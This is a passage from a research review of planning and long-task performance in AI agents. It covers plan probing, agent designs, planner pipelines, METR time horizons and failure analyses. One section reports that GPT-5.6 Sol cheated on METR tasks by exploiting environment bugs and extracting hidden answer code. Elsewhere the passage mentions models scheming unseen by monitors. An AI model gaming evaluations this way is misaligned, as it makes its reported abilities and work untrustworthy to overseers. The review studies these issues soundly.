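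The model size at which planning seems to begin therefore depends on the definition. Quite small models plan if any decodable information about the future counts, but if planning means writing a whole line of verse to prepare for its rhyme, it begins only above Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model. The right definition depends on its use. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to estimate the length of an answer in advance, so that an operator can set aside enough computing power. A probe is enough for that, even if the model never uses the information. Stopping a model from pursuing a hidden goal requires knowing which activations cause its behaviour, since editing the wrong ones would leave the goal in place.

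Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training does little to encourage models to plan backward. The training text always supplies the correct next word, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still has "an" in its context when it predicts the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a bad early choice can spoil what follows. A lot of this training may therefore encourage models more strongly to plan ahead.

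## Agent workflows with and without a separate planning step

Hanna and Ameisen changed a model's activations to find out what it had planned. With an agent, researchers can also change where the plan comes from and see whether the results change. The plan can come from the code, the prompt, the model itself, or a conventional planning program that the model calls.

### One question under three designs

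Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, use this question as an example: which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram? With their tools, the agent needs four steps to answer. It has to find Google, find Instagram, go from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee numbers. It can't look for the parent before it has found Instagram, but it can find Google at any point before the comparison.

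In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes this sequence into the code. One model call picks out the two names in the question, the code looks up each company and any parent company, and another model call compares the numbers. The model plans only where the code leaves it a choice. For example, if the code allows extra searches, the model might use one to check that both numbers are from the same year.

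In a whole-plan design, the model writes all four tool calls before the agent runs any of them. It has not yet looked up the parent company, so it writes a placeholder such as "the result of step 3". The model must work out from the question what information it will need and in what order. The resulting plan is good evidence of planning if the order did not come from an example in the prompt and the agent then follows the plan.

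In a step-by-step design, the model makes one call, reads the result and chooses the next. It might look up Instagram, read that Meta owns it, and then look up Meta. Each step is a reasonable reaction to the last result, so the model may never have thought more than one step ahead. An early choice that makes sense only because of a later step would be better evidence of planning. Suppose the task ends with a comparison between Meta and Google, and the comparison tool accepts only database identifiers. If the model notes Google's identifier during its first search, but doesn't when the tool also accepts names, it has probably taken the comparison into account.

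### Whole plans compared with one step at a time

Step-by-step agents are the usual choice because they can react to surprises. Otani and colleagues tested whether this makes them more accurate than agents that plan the whole task first. They used about 2,000 questions that require a chain of queries to a database of facts, and 1,000 that require searches of Wikipedia. Some of the Wikipedia questions combined up to five separate questions. Four models answered them all under both designs, with the same tools and nearly identical prompts. The whole-plan agent replanned the remaining steps only when a tool call failed.

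The accuracy of the two designs differed by less than four percentage points in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The table shows one typical result and the largest difference in each direction on a database and a Wikipedia set.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, whole plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database), GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
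| GraphQ (database), Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia), Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

The step-by-step agents read between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model rereads the tool descriptions and the history at every step. Output savings are less consistent. Otani and colleagues write that both of their reasoning models produced fewer output tokens with whole plans, but in their own figures only GPT-5-mini did, while Gemini 3 Flash produced more.

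Gemini's poor results with the step-by-step design may come partly from loops like those in the Tower of Hanoi experiments with a tool. On GraphQ, Gemini repeated an identical tool call in 36% of questions with the step-by-step design and in none with whole plans. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a plan all the way to the goal makes a model reconsider its approach instead of retrying the same call. But loops don't always reduce accuracy. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5-mini repeated a call in 40% of cases with the step-by-step design and 6% with whole plans, yet its accuracy was similar, at 59% and 61% respectively.

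These results suggest that the models can often work out a whole sequence of calls in advance. However, each prompt contained ten solved examples that the researchers had chosen because they resembled the question. A model asked about Google and Instagram might have seen the plan for a comparison of two other companies, and needed only to change the names. Rerunning the test with unrelated examples would show how much the models relied on them. The questions are also well defined, and the data do not change while the agent works. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step agents to keep an advantage in exploratory tasks, where an agent can't know what it needs until it has looked around.

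### Leaving the search to a planner

In the pipeline of La Malfa and colleagues, a language model turns a description in ordinary language into a PDDL domain and problem, and a separate planner, such as Fast Downward, searches for a plan. A coordinating model then reads the error messages from the planner and a validator, and chooses a specialised agent to repair the PDDL, such as one that corrects syntax or one that checks that events happen in a possible order. The coordinator can also write a new prompt for an agent suited to the task. After at most four rounds, a model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

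For the delivery from Paris to London, the model would write the rule that a truck can drive only between connected cities, and the planner would decide when the truck should drive. The planner guarantees that the plan is valid for the problem as the model described it. If the model omits the rule that the package must be in the truck before it can travel, the planner may return a plan that fits the description but would not work in practice. Success therefore shows that the model can describe a planning problem, which is useful, but not that it can solve one.

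The researchers compared the pipeline with the same models working alone on four sets of PlanBench problems. The averages are:

| Model | Alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |

The older Gemini model gained 15 points from the added structure, and the newer one, Gemini 3 Flash, gained almost nothing. But Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 2.4 points, so these problems were too easy to show whether the pipeline can help it. The Gemini results therefore don't establish that added structure stops mattering as models improve. GPT-5.4 doesn't fit that pattern either, since it is newer than GPT-5-mini and gained 70 points.

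All four models score between about 90% and 98% with the pipeline, so the gain depends mostly on how badly each model did alone. If GPT-5.4 scored badly alone because it reasoned little before answering, the planner was doing work that the model might otherwise have done in its chain of thought. Testing GPT-5.4 alone at several levels of reasoning would show whether this happened. Inconsistent scoring can't explain the whole gap, because the success rate varied by 7 points on average when GPT-5-mini graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The scoring could still be consistently biased, since a judge that compares answers with a reference plan may favour a planner's plans if a planner also wrote the reference.

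The pipeline can also make models perform worse on harder tasks. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone but only 20% with the pipeline, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%. GPT-5-mini, however, improved from about 13% to 34%. A model can also be too weak to benefit. On Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, GPT-4o solved nothing with or without the pipeline, while GPT-5-mini went from 0% to 34%.

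The benefit of added structure therefore depends on what a model can already do, and doesn't simply shrink with each generation. A model that can't describe the problem correctly gains nothing from a planner. One that can describe it but not solve it gains a lot, and one that can already solve it gains little or may lose accuracy in translating the problem for the planner. The gain can also vary by task for the same model. GPT-5.4 gained a lot on PlanBench, but on scheduling problems from Google's Natural Plan benchmark it scored 83% alone and 85% with the pipeline.

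### Whether agents follow the plans they write

If an agent doesn't follow its written plan, the plan is weak evidence about how the agent works. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on ALFWorld's household tasks, two web-browsing benchmarks, and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). They tested each model under three conditions: without a plan, with its own plan as text in the prompt, and with code that enforced a planning pattern.

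The researchers counted a text plan as followed if the agent carried out every step that their program could check, in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between. By this measure, agents followed 22% to 27% of their plans on the household tasks, 12% to 25% on the software bugs, and 42% to 68% on WebArena, one of the web benchmarks.

Models kept to longer plans less often, as one would expect with a pass/fail score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to 37% of its household plans with four or five steps. If its chance of keeping to each step were the same, that chance would be about 80%, and it would keep to about 23% of plans with six or seven steps. It kept to 21%, so compounding is enough to explain the drop. Gemma 4 kept to 50% of the shorter plans but only 5% of the longer ones, well below the 36% that the same calculation gives, so compounding explains only part of its drop.

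These percentages are uncertain because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. When two annotators judged 100 household runs, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the program and each annotator was about as weak. The percentages also depend on the grading rule. A grading prompt in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) treats any omitted step as a failure to follow the plan, even if the omission did not affect the answer. Under that rule, an agent that finds the right mug on the first shelf and sensibly skips the rest of its planned search would lose marks.

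Putting a model's own plan in its prompt barely helped. DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks was 44% without a plan and 48% with one. It reached 92% with the best of the enforced patterns, and Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from executing plans properly. But in that pattern, the agent writes several plans, tries each one, and submits the run a judge selects, so it has several chances to succeed. In another pattern, a coordinator splits the task into subgoals and passes them to other model calls, which raised DeepSeek's success rate to 84%, and to 96% after three retries.

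The simplest pattern, in which code carries out the model's initial plan unchanged, is the fairest test of enforcement. On the household tasks, DeepSeek scored 56% this way, 8 points more than with the plan as text. Qwen3.6 gained only 1 point, but Gemma rose from 15% to 52%. Gemma's low score without enforcement therefore seems to be largely due to its failure to carry out usable plans when it chose each action itself.

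The models were also poor at choosing among the patterns. DeepSeek succeeded on 72% of household tasks when it picked a pattern for each one, but would have succeeded on 92% by always using the best pattern.

### Training a model to decide when to plan

A step-by-step agent can also write a plan, follow it for a while and replace it when circumstances change. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to write or replace a plan. Their main test was Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters.

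In the first experiments, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and no extra training, did best when it planned at fixed, intermediate intervals and worse when it planned before every action or never. In a second environment, where the agent searches a network for a target, planning at every step also led to the most backtracking. Telling models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because they tended to plan either always or never.

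The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, with plans included every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward progress in the game and penalize each token used for planning. A second copy went through both stages with the same games, but the plans were removed from the text. The copy trained with plans learned faster and reached difficult goals more consistently.

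Without the imitation stage, the agent told to plan did worse than the one told only to act. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not produce useful planning in this small model, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding success is always enough. After both stages, the agent slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 to 0.379, while using 85% fewer tokens.

Reinforcement learning only modestly changed how the agent handled its plans. According to a language model that judged the games, the agent completed 20% of its plans after training, up from 16%, and sensibly replaced 41%, up from 35%. With a higher penalty on planning, the agent wrote fewer plans without doing much worse. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to plan internally, but it might instead have learned good habits that no longer required a plan. Only experiments on its activations,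 like those on rhymes, could distinguish these explanations.

### Comparisons needed before crediting the model

A planning step can raise an agent's score for reasons unrelated to planning. It gives the model more tokens for reasoning, and it may repeat instructions a designer put in the prompt. Three comparisons help rule out these explanations. Each keeps the model, tools and number of attempts constant.

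The simplest way to test the effect of a planning step is to remove the planning prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Plan to Action*, a study of 21,120 runs by coding agents. The standard prompt tells the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a patch and check it. All four models fixed fewer bugs without this plan, but the drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Devstral-small still followed most of the standard sequence, and GPT-5 mini followed part of it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training. If so, the order of steps in these two models' logs did not come only from the designer's plan, but the models may have been repeating a familiar routine instead of working out what each bug required.

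Another comparison replaces the model's plan with a good one from a person or a planner. If success rises sharply, the agent can carry out a better plan than it can write. Paglieri and colleagues' agent never collected a diamond, the last goal in Crafter, by itself, but it did when a person supplied the plans. This suggests that the agent was limited by its planning. But the person was watching the game and could react to events, so a fairer test would fix the plan in advance.

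A supplied plan can also make an agent do worse than it would with no plan. This happened to some agents when Liu and colleagues left the reproduction or checking step out of the plan. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the effect. Without the reproduction step, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 of the 497 tasks, and those failures are weak evidence about planning.

The remaining comparison keeps the steps of the model's plan but scrambles their order. An invented example shows what the three comparisons can reveal together:

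| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No planning prompt | 40% | 40% |
| Own plan | 60% | 60% |
| Good plan from an expert | 62% | 85% |
| Own plan with the steps scrambled | 42% | 59% |

Both agents gain 20 points from writing a plan. Agent A loses almost all of this gain when the steps are scrambled, and it does hardly any better with an expert's plan than with its own, so the gain can be credited to its planning. Agent B does nearly as well with scrambled steps. Its plan may have worked as a list of reminders, or the agent may have put the steps back in order as it worked.

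Liu and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by prompting agents to write the patch before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, and its success rate barely changed, from 38.3% with the standard order to 38.0% with the new one on the tasks where its results were stable. The new order was still workable, though, whereas a properly scrambled plan would require the agent to check a patch before writing it.

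An agent that restores the sensible order may only be following a habit, and tasks like the trip without luggage would reveal this. Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 mini instead adapts to the task. It often skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs, where the bug report probably already showed where the fault was, and followed the full sequence more closely on hard ones.

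## Long agent tasks: time horizons, full success and partial progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how large a job an agent can finish. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily since 2019, while success rates on particular long tasks have jumped from almost nothing. These trends differ for the same models because of how METR builds its scale.

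### From pass or fail to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model picks the file of a given type from four filenames, which takes a person about three seconds. The longest take up to 30 hours. METR hired professionals to do most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as each task's length. For the rest, researchers estimated how long a person would need.

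Each model attempts each task about eight times. Some tasks have a continuous score, but METR converts every result to pass or fail. The suite includes seven machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, for example, all rated at eight hours. An agent passes one only if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

The researchers then fit a success curve to each model's results:

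P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, σ is the S-shaped function from Huang and colleagues' formula, and h and β are estimated by the fit. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β makes the curve steeper. The curve crosses 80% at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. By this formula it passes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The constant failure rate that Ord proposed as a baseline would give 84%, 50% and 6%. The two curves are close on short tasks, so results on long tasks are the most useful for choosing between them.

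A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

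### A jump on eight-hour tasks and steady growth in the horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured the main models it tracks on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. Later measurements gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months, with faster growth since 2024.

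The seven RE-Bench tasks give a different impression. The table compares their pass rates with the same models' horizons on the original suite.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Success on eight-hour RE-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5 minutes | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 minutes | 11% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 4% |
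| o3 | 94 minutes | 40% |

The time horizon grew tenfold from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while success on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks never rose above 11%. o3's time horizon is less than twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its success rate on those tasks is ten times as high. A researcher who had tested the models only on RE-Bench would probably have reported an ability that appeared with o3.

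Success rates on single tasks can change even more abruptly. In March 2026, METR (2026) compared Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not mastered. Success went from 0% to 100% on one RE-Bench task, and from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three others. The 50% horizon grew two- to threefold between the two models.

The horizon grows steadily because the suite's tasks range from one second to 30 hours in length, so at any level of ability, some tasks are just coming within a model's reach. Each task may switch from failure to success suddenly, but the tasks switch at different times, so the fitted curve moves gradually. Pass/fail scoring can therefore produce a smooth trend if there are many tasks and their difficulty varies widely enough.

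This also makes rough forecasting easier. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, according to a note by one of its main authors (METR, 2026), whereas doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4. A forecaster using the long-run trend would have expected longer tasks to come within reach but underestimated how much longer. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that growth might have sped up in 2024.

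As with the classical planning problems, these results are not direct evidence about emergence with scale, because METR plots time horizons against release dates and successive models differ in more than size. Kwa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on long sequences of actions could explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024.

### How scoring and task choice move the horizon

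When Kwa and colleagues kept the continuous scores as a check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this gets more information from the eight-hour tasks, where weaker models make progress without matching a person. But it also overstates recent models' horizons, since averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching human performance half the time. Longer tasks more often have continuous scores, so this method probably overstates the growth rate too.

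Changing the tasks has similar effects. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates covered slightly different sets of models. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. Those tasks include RE-Bench, on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

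The estimated horizons also depend on how the curve is fitted. Until March 2026, METR's software contained a term that penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are somewhat too high.

A model's estimated 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

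Long tasks would limit such errors, but the suite has few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of these. None takes more than 30 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so the figure for Mythos Preview is better evidence that the model reached the limit of what the suite can measure than of its actual time horizon.

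### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The largest disagreement comes from deciding what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run with its standard agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

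METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

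Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an eight-hour task. It succeeds without cheating in three, cheats in four and fails without cheating in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the researcher leaves out the four cheating attempts. The first figure suits an employer who needs the work done within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task without cheating. In the actual evaluation, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that rule is less neutral than it seems. Fixing the bugs and running those tasks again would be better than any of the three rules.

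METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Using the trend this way is reasonable for judging one model, but it makes the trend weaker evidence against jumps. If researchers use the trend to decide which of several measurements to believe, they are more likely to dismiss a real jump as an error.

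### Longer tasks and real work

METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

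*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks than the earlier series, so they don't simply extend it.

Ramez Naam doubts that such trends carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with OpenAI's data on its own internal tasks, where the horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

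Both trends could be correct for their own tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or mistakes that an agent can't undo. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. However, no task scored above 8, and the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The results therefore don't show how quickly models improve on work as messy as research.

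### Full success and local goals

A person would give some credit to an agent that finishes most of a long job. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) scored the same runs for both full success and partial progress. They generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments, including finance, logistics and equipment maintenance. Each task has several parts, and later parts need the results of earlier ones.

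Before testing any model, the researchers had a scripted program complete each task, which showed that the task was possible. They measured the task's size by counting the tokens in the program's tool calls and their results, and sorted the tasks into five size bands, with upper limits from 64K to 1M tokens. Five models then attempted every task. Local-goal completion is the share of a task's goals that the agent has met by the end. Task success requires the agent to meet all the final requirements.

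| Model | Local goals, 64K | Local goals, 1M | Task success, 64K | Task success, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |

The choice of score can change which model looks better. On the largest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met more local goals than Gemini 3.8 Flash but completed fewer whole tasks.

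GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the finance environment show the same pattern as results on long sums. From the smallest tasks to the largest, its task success fell from 66.7% to zero, while its local-goal completion fell only from 93.7% to 85.8%. Compounding could explain most of the difference between these declines. If a task had 30 goals and the agent had an independent 85.8% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about 1% of the time.

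In the maintenance environment, FieldOps, by contrast, Gemini 3.8 Flash's task success fell from 96.7% to zero, and its local-goal completion fell almost as far, from 98.6% to 4.6%. With 30 tasks in each band, the zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The agent left nearly everything undone, so the strict score did not understate steady partial progress here.

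Partial credit smooths a performance curve when errors are scattered, such as when a model gets one digit of a sum wrong and the others right. It smooths the curve much less if one failure prevents all the later work, or if the agent gives up. In FieldOps, the pressures and flows recorded for one service constrain the services that depend on it, so an early failure could block many later goals.

Agents also often stopped early. Liu and colleagues examined failed runs, across all models and environments, in which the agent had submitted a final answer. On the largest tasks, 54.0% of these agents had met less than a quarter of their goals and had more than half of their permitted tool calls left, compared with 2.4% on the smallest tasks. Neither explanation is certain for Gemini in FieldOps, and the two end points don't show how abruptly its scores fell between them. Averaged over all seven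 environments, Gemini's local-goal completion fell gradually through the five bands, from 92% to 81%, 64%, 39% and 21%.

In six of the seven environments, agents met more goals on average on the largest tasks than on the smallest, but the share of goals they met fell because the number required grew faster.

### The steps a task needs and the steps an agent takes

In SkillHorizon, a task's size depends on the scripted run, not on how long an agent takes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of distinction in terms of steps. Its benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions that would complete it. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, from the search to the checkout. If an agent spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one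 part, the task is still short.

A researcher who measured a task's length by the number of steps the agent took could conclude that the length caused a failure when the failure had caused the extra steps. Suppose a booking agent needs 12 tool calls to buy a ticket, but a broken payment form makes it try 60 times before giving up. On a chart of success against steps taken, this attempt would look like a failure on a long task.

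Early stopping distorts the chart in the opposite direction. In SkillHorizon, some runs became so long that the software had to summarise the earlier conversation to make room. With equal weight for each combination of environment, task size and model, these runs averaged 1,159 tool calls and succeeded 41.1% of the time, while the others averaged 303 calls and succeeded 23.4% of the time. Longer runs did better even though larger tasks were harder. Liu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that summarising helps, because agents that give up early never run long enough to need a summary.

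HORIZON lengthens tasks in two ways. The first adds steps that even the best agent could not skip, such as permission checks before a command. The second combines several independent tasks into one, so the agent must also keep track of them. METR would not count most of the length added in the second way. It treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. A model could therefore succeed at long tasks under one definition and fail under the other.

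### Attributing long-task failures to planning

Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They had a language model read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause into seven categories. One category, planning error, covers both poor plans and poor choices of action. Others include misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, forgotten constraints and the build-up of earlier mistakes.

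They report that failures related to planning and memory become dominant as tasks get longer. The two groups are separate and one run can have several labels, so this doesn't mean that planning alone causes most failures. If an agent forgets a spending limit and then plans a purchase that exceeds it, the run may count under both forgetting and planning. The percentages for the seven categories could therefore add up to well over 100.

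The researchers checked the method on 40 runs. Agreement was 0.61 between human annotators and 0.84 between humans and the language model. Oota and colleagues found agreement of only 0.35 between annotators who judged whether agents followed their plans. But the 40 runs were spread over seven categories and four kinds of environment, leaving only a few examples of each. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to explaining failures from finished transcripts also applies here.

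Wang and colleagues conclude that larger base models alone will not be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. The change in the mix of failures doesn't establish this, because a larger model might make fewer errors of every kind even if planning errors were still the most common.

METR's researchers used different categories and got a different result. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each to a single category:

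| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

By this count, planning and tool choice account for 13% of GPT-4's failures and 19% of o1's. But repeating an action that has already failed could also count as bad planning, since the agent is choosing a step that will not get it closer to the goal. With those runs included, the share is 52% for GPT-4 and 25% for o1. Whether the share rises slightly or falls sharply from GPT-4 to o1 therefore depends on how repeated actions are classified. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it had passed more of the easy ones.

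## How researchers choose which agent behaviours to look for

Before researchers can count planning failures, as Kwa and colleagues did, someone has to decide that planning is worth measuring and then decide which failures count as planning failures. These choices determine which abilities researchers test and how hard they look for them, and so which ones they report as emergent.

### Where the candidates come from

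Some candidate behaviours come from theory or from comparison with people. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game that other researchers had developed to study human groups. People can solve it reliably by taking on complementary roles, so Riedl looked for such roles among agents. The comparison gives researchers a specific behaviour to test for, but agents might also succeed in a way that no human group does.

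Researchers also take behaviours from existing benchmarks, because a behaviour that already has a name and a dataset is easy to test again. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that about two in five reused earlier data. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a survey that sorts agent evaluations by capability. Planning is one of its standard categories, with work by Valmeekam and colleagues as the example.

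The behaviours researchers look for also depend on how they define an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which is about accomplishing tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which is about models directing their own process. A researcher using OpenAI's definition might measure how many tasks a system finishes, while one using Anthropic's might check who chose the steps.

Hanna and Ameisen studied latent planning because they worry that a model could scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims, without writing anything that would alert a monitor. But the behaviours they could test, such as choosing "an" before "accountant", are very different from scheming.

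Researchers less often start from customers' tasks. The shopping benchmark WebShop uses requests collected from real people, but the agent carries them out on a mock website. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) based *Emergence World* on the conditions that customers' agents would face, such as running for weeks alongside other agents. Their company, Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each of four towns used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Outcomes ranged from stable self-government to population collapse. Because there was only one town per condition, the differences could come from chance as well as from the models, just as a single training run per model size can mislead.

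Finally, researchers find behaviours by reading transcripts. Riedl noticed that agents running on Qwen3 got stuck in their reasoning. One typical agent had received feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, and kept rereading the instructions because no whole number lies between them. It had not accounted for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl named this behaviour "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and reduced it by adding a line to the prompt telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

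The prompt may also have contributed to the problem. It told agents to start with binary search (guessing the midpoint of the remaining range) and, in one condition, to adapt to the other agents as well. In some of the loops, agents were trying to do both. To find out how common the behaviour is, a researcher would have to define it and count it in new transcripts produced with several prompts.

### A hypothesis that failed

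Researchers sometimes look for a behaviour because they expect it to be absent. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the rhyme study for general readers, the team says it "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". The team expected the model to use two parallel paths, one to make the last word of a line fit the meaning and one to make it rhyme. In the paper itself, Lindsey and colleagues also give this kind of improvisation as their first hypothesis.

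Researchers who hope to find planning may accept the first sign of it, but these researchers had to give up their own explanation, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. Their method could also show that their explanation was wrong, because it traced influences on "rabbit" back through the whole text. If they had examined only the last word, they might have seen rhyme and meaning combine there and thought this confirmed their explanation.

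Lindsey and colleagues also labelled the features before they saw the results of changing those features, so they could not relabel a feature to fit its effect. But both accounts of what the team expected appeared after the experiment, on the same day. The team acknowledges that it published the cases where its method worked, and a surprising result doesn't remove that selection.

### How a search creates apparent emergence

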